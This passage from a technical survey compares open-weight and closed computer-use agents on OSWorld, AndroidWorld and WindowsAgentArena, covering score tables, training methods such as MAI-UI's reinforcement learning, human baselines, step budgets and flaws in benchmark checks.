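
| Model | Developer's own score | Official score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta, closed) | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 85.0% | 86.0% |

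The figures for Muse Spark 1.1 agree closely even though Meta allowed up to 200 steps and XLANG Lab only 100. Apparently a model this capable has either finished or failed by step 100 on nearly every task. However, a developer that doubts its own figure has little reason to ask for an official test, so these three figures may be more reliable than average. Kimi K3 has no entry in the official results up to 7 August.

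If Moonshot AI's figure is off by a similar amount, Kimi K3's true rate is in the low to mid eighties. Kimi K3 would probably still be ahead of Holo3, which it leads by 4.4 points, or about 16 tasks, but it would be unclear whether it is ahead of Nex-N2.5-Pro.

### The series beside Claude Fable 5

The table starts with EvoCUA-32B and includes Claude Fable 5 for comparison. Where a size is missing, the leaderboards don't give one.

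| Date (2026) | Model | Size | Score | Step budget | Who measured it | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 January | EvoCUA-32B | 32B | 56.7% | 50 | Official, 1 run | Released |
| 31 January | Kimi K2.5 | – | 63.3% | 100 | Official, 1 run | Released |
| 27 March | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32B | 55.4% | 50 | Official, 1 run | Released |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 1T, 32B active | 73.1% | 100 | Official, 1 run | Released |
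| 20 April | Holo3-35B-A3B | 35B, 3B active | 80.4% | 100 | Official, 2 runs | Released 31 March, Apache 2.0 |
| 8 June | MiniMax M3 | – | 75.2% | 100 | Official, 1 run | Released |
| July | Kimi K3 | 2.8T, 104B active | 84.8% | Not stated | Moonshot AI | Released, own licence |
| 1 August | Claude Fable 5 | Not public | 86.0% | 100 | Official, 1 run | Closed |
| October | Nex-N2.5-Pro | – | 82.2% | Not stated | Nex-AGI | Model card on Hugging Face |

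In official results alone, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 5.6 points in August. Including Kimi K3's self-reported score reduces the lead to 1.2 points, or four to five tasks. This smaller gap could easily be chance, because Claude Fable 5's score comes from one run and Holo3's two runs differed by more than 1.2 points.

Progress within the open-weight series slowed as scores rose, partly because fewer tasks were left to solve. The record rose by 23.7 points between early January and 20 April, then by another 4.4 points by July, and neither of the autumn results beat it. Kimi K3 fails about 56 of the 369 tasks, roughly a fifth fewer than the 72 or so that Holo3 failed. There was still some room for improvement, since a composite agent that can also write code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, reached an official 90.2% in July.

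### Newer models that don't fit the series

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a reported OSWorld score of 86.1%, which would be the open-weight record if people could download the model. The company launched it on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. According to 于 (2026), in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*, the model could respond to images and operate graphical interfaces, and Alibaba promised to release the weights the following week, a first for its Max class.

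Alibaba then released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), describes this model as the base for Qwen3.8-Max, which doesn't necessarily mean the two are the same. On the download page, Qwen labels it a text-generation model, the architecture tag ends in "text", and the sample code sends it only written messages. A model that takes no images can't work from screenshots. Someone could give it the accessibility tree, as Xie and colleagues did with Mixtral and Llama, or have it plan for a second model that reads the screen, but either would be a different agent from the one that scored 86.1%. That score belongs with the closed models unless Alibaba releases the version that takes images.

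Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August under Apache 2.0, is a smaller open-weight Qwen option for computer use. It takes images and video as input and can run on a home graphics card once compressed. 智东西 reports that it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified, but doesn't give the score. The report also includes a commentator's warning that the results came mainly from Alibaba's own tests. Qwen3.8-27B has fewer parameters than Holo3-35B-A3B but needs about nine times as much computation per token because it is a dense model.

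H Company announced Holo4, the successor to Holo3, on 28 September (Theillard 2026, *Holo4*). It has two versions, 35B-A3B and 27B, both with downloadable weights. H Company recommends the 27B version for complicated tasks and unfamiliar environments, and the 35B-A3B version for speed. The official results in Yutori's copy end seven weeks before Holo4's release. Any comparison with Holo3 would also depend on what the agent was allowed to do. Holo4 can click and type, write and run code, and call other software directly, often within a single task, which could give it a similar advantage to AutoGLM-OS's.

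Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The company trained it on hundreds of task types together and reports gains on all of them in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It had promised the weights by 4 November, and 问舟 reported their release on 5 November. The main comparison chart in the announcement covers coding, science and knowledge work.

Kimi K3's 84.8% cannot be assumed to hold for the new model, because further training can weaken one skill while strengthening others, as EvoCUA-32B's lower grounding score showed. A decline seems unlikely, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.0% with Python on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, compared with 83.4% for Kimi K3. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, the score with Python rose from 85.7% to 95.4%. Neither test involves operating a computer.

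Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) reports that the company added vision and computer use to its flagship general model at the same time. Tencent (2026) said it would release the weights within days. In early 2025, a Chinese company that wanted an open-weight computer-use agent built a separate model for it, as ByteDance did with UI-TARS.

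## Progress on Android phones and on Windows

OSWorld tests agents only on Ubuntu. Open-weight models progressed at different speeds on Android and Windows. On AndroidWorld, H Company's Holo4-27B scored 85.1% in September 2026, compared with 80.0% for people. On WindowsAgentArena, the best open-weight model in published comparisons reached 66.2% in August 2026, compared with 74.5% for people.

### AndroidWorld from 2024 to 2026

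Rawles and colleagues published AndroidWorld with their own agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, read the phone's accessibility tree and completed 30.6% of the tasks. In January 2025, a version of the small Qwen2-VL-2B fine-tuned for operating screens completed 9.0%. ByteDance's UI-TARS-72B, trained mainly on recorded computer and phone use, scored 46.6% the same month.

According to the comparison in *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two more open-weight models had reached about 66% by August: UI-Venus-72B and GUI-Owl-7B, which is a tenth of the size. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 77.6% for the next version of UI-Venus.

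| Date | Model | AndroidWorld score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 9.0% |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS-72B | 46.6% |
| August 2025 | UI-Venus-72B | 65.9% |
| August 2025 | GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% |
| December 2025 | MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% |
| February 2026 | UI-Venus-1.5 | 77.6% |
| June 2026 | Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 79.3% |
| September 2026 | Holo4-27B | 85.1% |
| | People | 80.0% |

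These scores come from the models' developers. Each of the 116 tasks is worth 0.86 points, so Holo3.1 was less than one task short of the human rate and Holo4-27B is about six tasks above it. The random values in the tasks can also move a score by several points, as Rawles and colleagues found with their own agent.

The table leaves out UI-Voyager, a 4B agent from March 2026, because its developers trained it on AndroidWorld's own templates. *UI-Voyager* (2026) describes how they generated more than 7,000 training tasks by changing the replaceable parts of each task and the phone's starting state. The names and dates in the test would be new to the agent, but it had already practised on the same tasks and apps.

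### How MAI-UI improved on phones

MAI-UI comes from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which also made GUI-Owl, and starts from Qwen3-VL. Zhou and colleagues trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on live emulated phones. The AndroidWorld scores for three sizes show what each stage added:

| Size | Qwen3-VL as released | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
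| 2B | 36.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| 8B | 47.6% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| 32B | 57.3% | 69.8% | 73.3% |

The imitation stage produced most of the gain at every size. The team took tasks from app manuals, experts and public datasets, then had a language model vary them. Some variations changed a detail, such as a date range, and others replaced the object of the task but kept the same apps. Human annotators and existing agents carried out the tasks.

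Agents often failed these tasks, but a failed attempt may contain many good steps before the first mistake. The team therefore used a judge model to find those steps in each failed attempt and kept them for training. The team then repeatedly trained the model, let it try the tasks again and added its best new attempts to the data.

For reinforcement learning, the team ran up to 512 emulated phones at once on ten cloud servers, with more than 35 apps installed. The method was a version of GRPO with 16 attempts in each group. Three additions mattered:

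- The system sorted tasks into four bands by the model's current success rate and moved gradually from easy ones to hard ones.
- The reward included a penalty for repeating an action or a short cycle of actions.
- When all the attempts in a group failed, the system added stored successes, much as Li and colleagues had done for DART.

Standard GRPO raised the 8B model's score by 1.8 points, and the full method raised it by 6.0. The difference is about five tasks, which suggests that the full method is better but is not conclusive, because scores on this benchmark vary so much. The model's score also rose with the step limit used in training, from 66.4% at 15 steps to 68.5% at 30 and 70.7% at 50. Increasing the number of emulators from 32 to 512 raised the final score from 65.5% to 70.7%.

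Live practice exposed the agent to interruptions that recordings rarely contain. In one example, a request for permission to send notifications appeared while the agent was creating a contact. The agent dismissed the request and continued, while the version without reinforcement learning often failed to recover from such interruptions.

Zhou and colleagues also combined the 2B model, running on the phone, with the 32B model in the cloud. The small model checks its progress every few steps. If it has gone off course, it writes a summary of the problem and hands the task to the cloud model, unless the screen contains private data such as a password. This raised the small model's success rate by a third, and the small model finished about 40% of the tasks without help from the cloud.

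The largest MAI-UI model, with 235B parameters, scored 76.7% on AndroidWorld. The benchmark's public results table lists that model and the 32B version as closed, so the family's best open-weight score is 70.7%.

### What Holo3.1 and Holo4 added

Holo3-35B-A3B had the best official open-weight score on OSWorld in spring 2026, but it completed only 67% of AndroidWorld's tasks, fewer than MAI-UI-8B did. H Company wrote in *Holo3.1* (2026) that strong results in one setting had not necessarily carried over to others, such as phones and other developers' harnesses.

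Holo3.1, released on 2 June, extended the model from browsers and desktops to phones. The 35B-A3B version's score rose to 79.3%, and the 4B and 9B versions improved from 58% to 72%. Since the 35B-A3B version stayed the same size, its gain must come from its training or its harness. H Company has not published the phone data or the training method, so readers cannot tell which change mattered most.

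H Company also trained Holo3.1 to use function calling, a common format in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments. Holo3 had used only its own structured format. The company reports nearly equal results with the two formats on OSWorld and its internal tests. Function calling should help developers who run the model in other harnesses, but it probably explains little of the gain on phones.

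According to LLM Reference, Holo4-27B's 85.1% is an average of two to four runs in H Company's own harness, and each task cost about eight cents. Holo4-35B-A3B scored 77.6% in the same harness, slightly below Holo3.1-35B-A3B. Of the two Holo4 models, only the dense 27B scored above the human rate.

### Higher scores in the public table

AndroidWorld's public results table lists much higher scores, up to 97.4%. Developers submit these scores themselves, and according to the table, nobody verifies them independently. Users reported that the code for one high-scoring agent did not work, and that some of its published attempts were labeled as successes despite containing incorrect actions. The agent's developers later corrected one of these labels.

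None of the entries above 90% is an open-weight model working alone. AGI-0, a closed agent, scored 97.4%. The next entry, at 94.8%, combines two Claude models, and two others at 91.4% combine models from different companies. The table marks several of these systems as open, but that refers to the agent's code. Anyone can download the code for the 94.8% agent, for example, but must still pay Anthropic to use the models.

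### The same tasks in unfamiliar apps

A high AndroidWorld score may also reflect familiarity with the benchmark's 20 apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested this by giving agents equivalent tasks in new apps. Eleven agents that received only the written instruction averaged 38.7% on the original apps and 27.3% on the new ones, and each did worse there.

The agents that scored highest on the original apps lost the most. On tasks taken from AndroidWorld, UI-Voyager, which had trained on the benchmark's templates, lost 25.3 points. Special training can't be the only cause of the drops, since Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29.0. MAI-UI-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each lost between 13 and 19 points.

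The new apps could be harder to use, and the effect varied greatly from app to app. But the drops are large enough that Holo4-27B's five-point lead over people on AndroidWorld doesn't show that it would match them in an app it has never seen. The study's published averages don't include Holo4.

### WindowsAgentArena from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's agent Navi completed 19.5% of WindowsAgentArena's tasks in 2024, when Bonatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark. Open-weight models did no better for most of 2025. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists UI-TARS-72B-DPO at 17.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 9.7%, both with 50 steps.

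Qwen3-VL was a clear improvement. Wizwand's *Operating System Agent Control on WindowsAgentArena*, a page that collects scores from papers, lists Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct at 31.7% with 50 steps. Wizwand's *Computer Use Accuracy on WindowsAgentArena*, which draws on a different paper, lists it at 30.9%, a difference of about one task. The version that reasons before answering scored 35.7% in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026).

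Much better results appeared in 2026. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) gives the most useful comparison, listing many models alongside its own open-weight agent. The table below adds GUI-Owl-1.5 from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026).

| Model | Weights | WindowsAgentArena score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoCUA-8B | Open | 37.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | Open | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 47.1% |
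| UI-TARS-2 | Closed | 50.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Open | 56.5% |
| UI-Mate-9B | Open | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 63.3% |
| UI-Mate-27B | Open | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.4% |
| People | | 74.5% |

UI-Mate-27B leads Kimi K2.6 by only four or five tasks, and Tencent tuned its own agent, so their order is uncertain. Its lead over its base model, Qwen3.6-27B, is much larger. The base model scored 47.1%, and UI-Mate-27B scored 19.1 points more with the same number of parameters. Tencent trained UI-Mate-27B by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, and used a map of software skills to find operations missing from the training data.

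### Which UI-TARS-1.5 scored 42.1%?

Several comparisons list a WindowsAgentArena score of 42.1% for UI-TARS-1.5. *UI-Mate* and Wizwand both attribute this score to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the downloadable model, almost certainly by mistake.

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* lists the score under "UI-TARS-1.5", without "7B". The same row gives 42.5% on OSWorld and 64.2% on AndroidWorld. The 7B model has an official OSWorld score of 27.4%. Zhou and colleagues list it at 30.0% on AndroidWorld and give the 64.2% in a separate row. ByteDance also treats UI-TARS-1.5 and the 7B model as different models in its model card.

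Bu and colleagues report that the 7B model scored 15.9% on WindowsAgentArena with 50 steps, which fits its other results much better than 42.1% does. The 42.1% score therefore belongs to the stronger model that ByteDance never released. Counting it as an open-weight score would make progress on Windows in early 2025 look far faster than it was.

### The three systems compared

A fair comparison between operating systems needs the same model on each. The figures below are mostly developers' own.

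| Model | OSWorld | AndroidWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B-Instruct | 43.5% | 67.9% | 25.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 56.5% | 69.8% | 44.8% |
| UI-TARS-2 (closed) | 47.5% | 73.3% | 50.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7% | – | 56.5% |
| ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | – | 38.1% |
| UI-Mate-9B | 66.2% | – | 61.7% |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.0% | – | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 83.4% | – | 69.3% |
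| People | 72.4% | 80.0% | 74.5% |

Small models do relatively well on phones. The 32B version of GUI-Owl-1.5 scored only two points higher than the 2B version on AndroidWorld, but 13 points higher on OSWorld and 19 points higher on WindowsAgentArena. One likely reason is that a phone usually shows one app at a time, with fewer and larger buttons than a desktop program.

EvoCUA-32B scored the same on WindowsAgentArena as on OSWorld, and UI-TARS-2 scored slightly higher, but ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B scored more than 30 points lower. The lag on Windows is clearest among the strongest models, which exceed the human success rate on OSWorld but not on WindowsAgentArena.

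### Why Windows lags

One explanation is that models get less training on Windows. The two 9B agents in the table are good evidence that training matters, because both started from Qwen3.5-9B. ScaleCUA scored slightly higher than UI-Mate on OSWorld but 23.6 points lower on Windows. Its Windows score was almost the same as the untrained base model's, at 37.5%, so most of what it had gained on OSWorld evidently did not carry over.

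A shortage of Windows recordings is a less convincing cause, because AgentNet, the public collection behind OpenCUA, has more than twice as many recordings from Windows as from Ubuntu. Many teams' agents lack practice on live Windows machines with automatic checks. Several of the agents described here practised only on Linux, although ByteDance's training platform also ran Windows, and Bu and colleagues collected attempts on both systems.

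Unfamiliarity with Windows also does not easily explain which kinds of task agents fail. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B, running in an improved harness, completed 71% of the tasks involving the system itself but only 21% of those involving office software. If unfamiliarity with Windows were the main problem, the agent should have done worst on the system tasks.

The second explanation is that developers pay less attention to this benchmark. H Company tested Holo3.1 on OSWorld and AndroidWorld but published no WindowsAgentArena score, and ByteDance's comparison gives no Windows scores for the Claude and OpenAI agents it lists. A developer who doesn't test on Windows is unlikely to notice that its harness works badly on it.

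The harness can greatly affect a model's score. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored about 31% in its basic set-up, 38.2% in Agent S3, 44.7% in GUI-HARVEST and 45.3% in OS-Symphony. Some of these frameworks make extra model calls or use additional models, so their scores don't reflect the model alone. Still, a rise of 14 points without retraining suggests that some low scores on Windows reflect poor set-ups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 6.4% with 50 steps in Bu and colleagues' comparison is probably another example, since the model's official OSWorld score was 35.6%.

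WindowsAgentArena may also still contain faulty tasks because it has received less attention. Most of its tasks come from the version of OSWorld that XLANG Lab later repaired, and any bad checks among them could still reject correct work. Such faults might help explain why the best open-weight and closed models all score between 66% and 71%, but nobody has published a count of them.

Both explanations have some support. Differences in training best explain the gap between ScaleCUA and UI-Mate, while weak harnesses probably explain many of the low scores from 2025. Neither problem is specific to open-weight models. GPT-5.5 also scored below the human rate on Windows, and it led UI-Mate-27B by only 4.2 points.

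### Whether training on one system helps on another

OpenCUA showed that recordings from Windows and macOS improve a model's score on Ubuntu. Later experiments tested transfer in other directions, with mixed results.

The largest gain came from ByteDance's reinforcement learning for UI-TARS-2, most of which took place in a browser. It raised the AndroidWorld score from 64.6% to 73.3%, or about ten more tasks. Browsing a website and using a phone app involve many of the same actions, such as filling in forms and going back after a wrong turn.

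*InfiniteWeb* (2026) describes in more detail how such transfer can work. It trained an agent on generated websites, and the agent improved across OSWorld's desktop tasks. The paper then examines tasks that the original agent failed in every run and the trained agent completed in every run. One task was to change the language of the code editor VS Code to Arabic. The original agent looked through part of the list, decided that Arabic was missing and stopped after five steps, while the trained agent kept searching and found it within 15. In another task, the original agent searched for Spotify in Ubuntu's software centre and declared the task complete without clicking "Install". Persistence and checking that a job is finished are useful on any system, but examples selected this way don't show how often the training helped.

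Moving from Ubuntu to Windows has been less successful when agents write commands as well as click. *OS-Helix* (2026) reports three WindowsAgentArena scores for a 27B model:

- With clicks and typing only, it completed 40.8% of the tasks.
- When it could also write Python code, but had no extra training, it completed 56.4%.
- After training on Ubuntu, it completed 58.0%.

Letting the agent write code therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain, and training added only about two tasks. In failed attempts, the trained agent often had the right plan but used Linux-style commands that don't work on Windows.

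*HybridCUA* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results for a 9B agent that practised only with Linux commands. The agent scored 36.0% on WindowsAgentArena, compared with 32.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, and used commands for PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. The developers conclude that it had learned when to use a command instead of clicking. However, the Qwen model could only click and type, so some of the four-point difference may come from being able to use commands rather than from the training.

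Improvements to a harness can transfer too. GUI-HARVEST chose its harness using OSWorld, then froze everything except the parts needed to connect it to Windows. Compared with Agent S3, the harness raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 13.9.

Training one model for several systems creates problems of its own, because the available actions and the right habits differ. For GUI-Owl-1.5, Tongyi Lab made each training update from one kind of device at a time:

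θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − ηg(dₛ)

Here θₛ stands for the model's parameters at update s, dₛ is the device chosen for that update, g(dₛ) is the gradient from that device's tasks, and η sets the size of the change. The lab found that this made training more stable and preserved the model's ability to work across devices. *UI-MOPD* (2026) instead trains two 32B teachers, one for desktops and one for phones, and then uses both to train a single 8B model. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes one agent for phones, desktops and the web.

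Even the strongest closed models perform much better on some operating systems than on others. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering several operating systems, people completed between 72.6% and 83.3% of the tasks on each system. GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all exceeded the human rate on Linux, but the best model was 25.6 percentage points below people on macOS and 33.5 points below them on iOS.

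## Human baselines and what a success rate measures

The human rates for OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WindowsAgentArena come from three small tests that the benchmarks' developers published in 2024. The testers had different backgrounds and worked under different conditions, so "above the human rate" means something different on each benchmark.

### Who did the tasks

Xie and colleagues measured the human baseline for OSWorld with college computer science majors who had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or used the programs. Their median time was 111.94 seconds per task, though many tasks took 15 minutes or more. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, in a median of 35 seconds.

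The students' success rates varied little between kinds of software, from 70.5% on everyday programs such as Chrome to 75.0% on the operating system. Each category's rate corresponds to a whole number of completed tasks, for a total of 267 out of 369, so the baseline appears to be a single pass-or-fail attempt at each task. The paper's section on human performance does not give the number of students.

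WindowsAgentArena's baseline comes from one person, whom Bonatti and colleagues describe as a casual Windows user. This person spent about an hour and a half on the benchmark in five sittings, or roughly 35 seconds for each of the 154 tasks, and could not get help from other people or the internet. The tester first had to decide whether a task was possible, and scored a success for correctly identifying an impossible one. After a failure, the researchers demonstrated a correct solution and had the tester repeat it so that they could count the steps, but they still recorded the task as a failure.

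People working from the phone's screen completed 80.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks, according to the paper by Rawles and colleagues. People also completed 100% of a second set of tasks, simple web exercises that the team had adapted for phones, so difficulty with the emulated phone is unlikely to explain the failures on AndroidWorld. The team's own agent took 2.5 to 3.9 minutes per task, depending on its input. Agents took about three times as long as people on average, so people probably needed about a minute.

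| Benchmark | Who did the tasks | Time per task | Human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the programs | Median 112 seconds | 72.36% |
| AndroidWorld | People working from the phone's screen | About a minute, estimated from agents' times | 80.0% |
| WindowsAgentArena | One casual Windows user | About 35 seconds on average | 74.5% |

### Why people failed

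The human tester for WindowsAgentArena completed 91.7% of the tasks in small utilities such as Notepad and Clock and 83.3% of the spreadsheet tasks, but only nine of the 21 tasks in the video player VLC. The spreadsheet tasks took 15.3 steps on average and the VLC tasks only 6.6, so length was not the main reason for the low VLC score. Across the whole benchmark, success barely correlated with the number of steps (−0.11) but had a strong negative correlation with how hard the tester found the task (−0.77).

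Many of the VLC tasks involve settings that a casual user would never have opened, such as the one that removes the traffic cone from the start-up screen. Someone who doesn't know where such a setting is and can't look it up will probably fail, however carefully they work. A tester who knew VLC well enough to pass all 21 tasks would have raised the human rate from 74.5% to about 82%.

Epoch AI points out that Xie and colleagues did not analyze the students' errors. It assumes that ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and a lack of motivation all contributed to the errors, and that many of the longest times came from students learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

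### Why 72.36% is not a ceiling

The students were new to the software, so 72.36% is a beginner's success rate. An office worker who uses LibreOffice every day would presumably complete more of the document and spreadsheet tasks, and finish them faster.

People can also score above the human baseline. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, had two computer science graduate students write out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for every OSWorld task. They then carried out each sequence on the benchmark's own virtual machine and passed the check on all 369 tasks. This was not a fair test of skill, because the students had the forum answers that many tasks were based on and, for the office tasks, the reference files. But it shows that people can reach 100% if they have enough time and know what the check requires.

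The students' 72.36% success rate also dates from before July 2025, when XLANG Lab loosened many checks that had rejected correct work. Some of the students' 102 failures may have been correct solutions, so the same students would probably score somewhat higher today. The old rate is still the standard comparison. For example, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares 2026 scores with it. An open-weight model that passes this rate has had extensive training on computer tasks, while the students were beginners who took an earlier version of the test.

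### How many steps and minutes agents need

A success rate doesn't measure how long the agent took. In *OSWorld-Human*, the average number of actions per task ranged from 2.8 in GIMP to 13.2 in the spreadsheet program. Abhyankar and colleagues also counted groups of actions that someone could carry out after looking at the screen once, such as clicking a text box, typing and pressing Enter. The spreadsheet average was 4.5 of these groups per task.

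They then compared these sequences with the published attempts of 16 agents, using a score that falls when an agent wastes steps. For task i, let rᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, hᵢ the number of steps in the human sequence, and aᵢ the number the agent took. Let f be the average number of steps on failed tasks, S the step budget and n the number of tasks. Then

weighted efficiency score = (1/n) × (r₁h₁/a₁ + … + rₙhₙ/aₙ) × (1 − f/S)

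The best agent in the comparison was Agent S2, a composite that used Google's Gemini 2.5. It had a success rate of 41.4% and an efficiency score of 15.6%, or 9.6% when measured against the grouped sequences.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These multiples come from dividing a success rate of 41.4% by efficiency scores of 15.6% and 9.6%, so they include a penalty for failed tasks and don't directly count steps. For example, if an agent finishes 40% of its tasks, always in twice the necessary steps, and uses 60% of its budget on an average failure, its efficiency score is 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 8%. Dividing 40 by 8 gives 5, although the agent took only twice as many steps as a person on the tasks it finished.

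Among open-weight models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded slightly more often than UI-TARS-72B-DPO (26.5% compared with 23.7%), but its efficiency score was much lower (6.6% compared with 11.0%). It was allowed 100 steps instead of 50, which gave it more opportunity to take unnecessary ones.

Agents lagged much further behind people in time than in number of steps. Changing two paragraphs to double spacing took an agent 12 minutes, while Abhyankar and colleagues estimate that a person with basic skills would need less than 30 seconds. They timed two composite agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks. Planning took more than half the time, and clicks and keystrokes took less than 2%. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each request to the model included the history of all previous steps.

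Failures could take even longer. GTA1 used all 100 steps trying to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, 72 of them in loops. In one loop, which lasted 27 minutes, the planning model correctly specified a click on the list of search engines, but the grounding model kept returning a point near the browser's tabs.

By September 2026, the fastest closed models were about as fast as the students. Aggarwal and colleagues ran many models on identical virtual machines and started the clock when the agent received its instruction. To save time, they used 50 OSWorld tasks, chosen to give scores and rankings similar to those from the longer test. On these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds per task. The students' 112 seconds is a median over all 369 tasks, so the two times are only roughly comparable.

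Open-weight models were considerably slower. Kimi K3, at its highest reasoning effort, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at high effort but took 4.4 times as long. Astra averaged 90 seconds per task at medium effort and 127 at extra-high, which suggests Kimi K3 took about seven to nine minutes. For each open-weight model tested, at least one closed model did as well or better in less time, and at least one did so for less money. These times also depend on the hardware, which can vary a great deal between hosts of an open-weight model.

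### What the OSWorld tasks contain

One of the two authors of Epoch AI's review inspected and classified every OSWorld task, and the other checked a random sample. They adjusted most of their percentages to reflect how often they agreed. Their findings affect scores in different directions:

| Finding | Share of tasks | Likely effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A terminal alone is enough | About 15% | Raises scores for agents that are good at typing commands |
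| Commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking | A further 30% | Raises scores for the same agents |
| Serious errors | About 10% | Wrong answers and strict checks lower scores, lax checks raise them |
| Dependence on live websites | About 10% | Usually lowers scores when a site changes |
| Instructions changed since the July 2025 repair | About 10% | Raises later scores if the old wording made tasks harder |

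The first two findings mean that an agent can complete almost half of the tasks with little or no use of menus and buttons. In one task, the user wants to force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line, so the intended solution is to type a command. In another, the agent has to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a short Python script.

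An agent can write scripts without a special coding tool, because it can open a terminal and type. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages for handling spreadsheets during a task about extracting contact details from documents. The official leaderboard separates agents that have a coding tool from those that don't, but the latter can still write scripts in a terminal window. An improved score can therefore come from better programming instead of better use of the screen, though the difference matters less to someone who only wants the work done.

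Some errors can fail an agent that did the job properly. One task requires the median price from a table, which Epoch AI calculated as 25.27, but the reference answer is 24.93. In another, the user wants a rental car "from the 10th to the 11th", but the check also requires a pick-up and return time of noon. Other checks are too lenient. In one task, a spreadsheet's cells are too large on the screen and the agent should zoom out a little from 260%, but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

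Many more tasks are ambiguous without being clearly wrong. In one presentation task, the agent has to "align" text boxes on three slides, two of which contain grouped boxes. The instruction could mean aligning the text or the box, and the first box or the whole group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a reasonable person could work out the answer. They argue that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the students completed 72%. But the students may have guessed correctly on other ambiguous tasks, so that limit applies only to ambiguity that made them fail.

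An agent can score above 90% even if a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, because a lax check is easy to pass, the agent may happen to choose the interpretation that a strict check expects, and XLANG Lab has continued to revise the tasks. For *OSWorld-Human*, two graduate students also passed every check, including any faulty ones. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark increasingly measures how well an agent guesses what the checks require, which may differ from what a real user wants.

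One of the live-website tasks is to find the cheapest hotel in New York, and its checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code. If TripAdvisor reorganizes the page, every agent will fail the task. Because of such changes and the revised instructions, even two OSWorld-Verified scores may come from slightly different tests.

### How far the set-up moves a score

The step budget can change not only a model's score but also how close it appears to be to its rivals. These are official results from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard:

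| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA-72B (open) | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-7B (open) | 24.3% | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

OpenCUA-72B trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.9 points at 15 steps and by 17.9 points at 100. Claude's success rate rose substantially with the extra steps, while OpenCUA-72B's barely rose after the fiftieth. The 15-step result alone could suggest that open-weight models had nearly caught up.

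Allowing more steps can lower an agent's score. OpenCUA-7B scored 1.6 points lower at 100 steps than at 50. It had three runs at each budget, with standard deviations of about half a point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is that the agent keeps acting after the task is complete and spoils the result, a behavior seen in OpenCUA's test runs. Claude Sonnet 4's score also fell, by 2.5 points, but it had only one run at each budget.

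The amount of work in a "step" can vary. Some harnesses let a model send a batch of several actions in one answer, and GPT-6 Astra finished its OSWorld tasks in an average of 5.9 such batches. If a harness counts each answer as one step, a model that batches its actions can do more within 15 steps than one that sends one action per answer.

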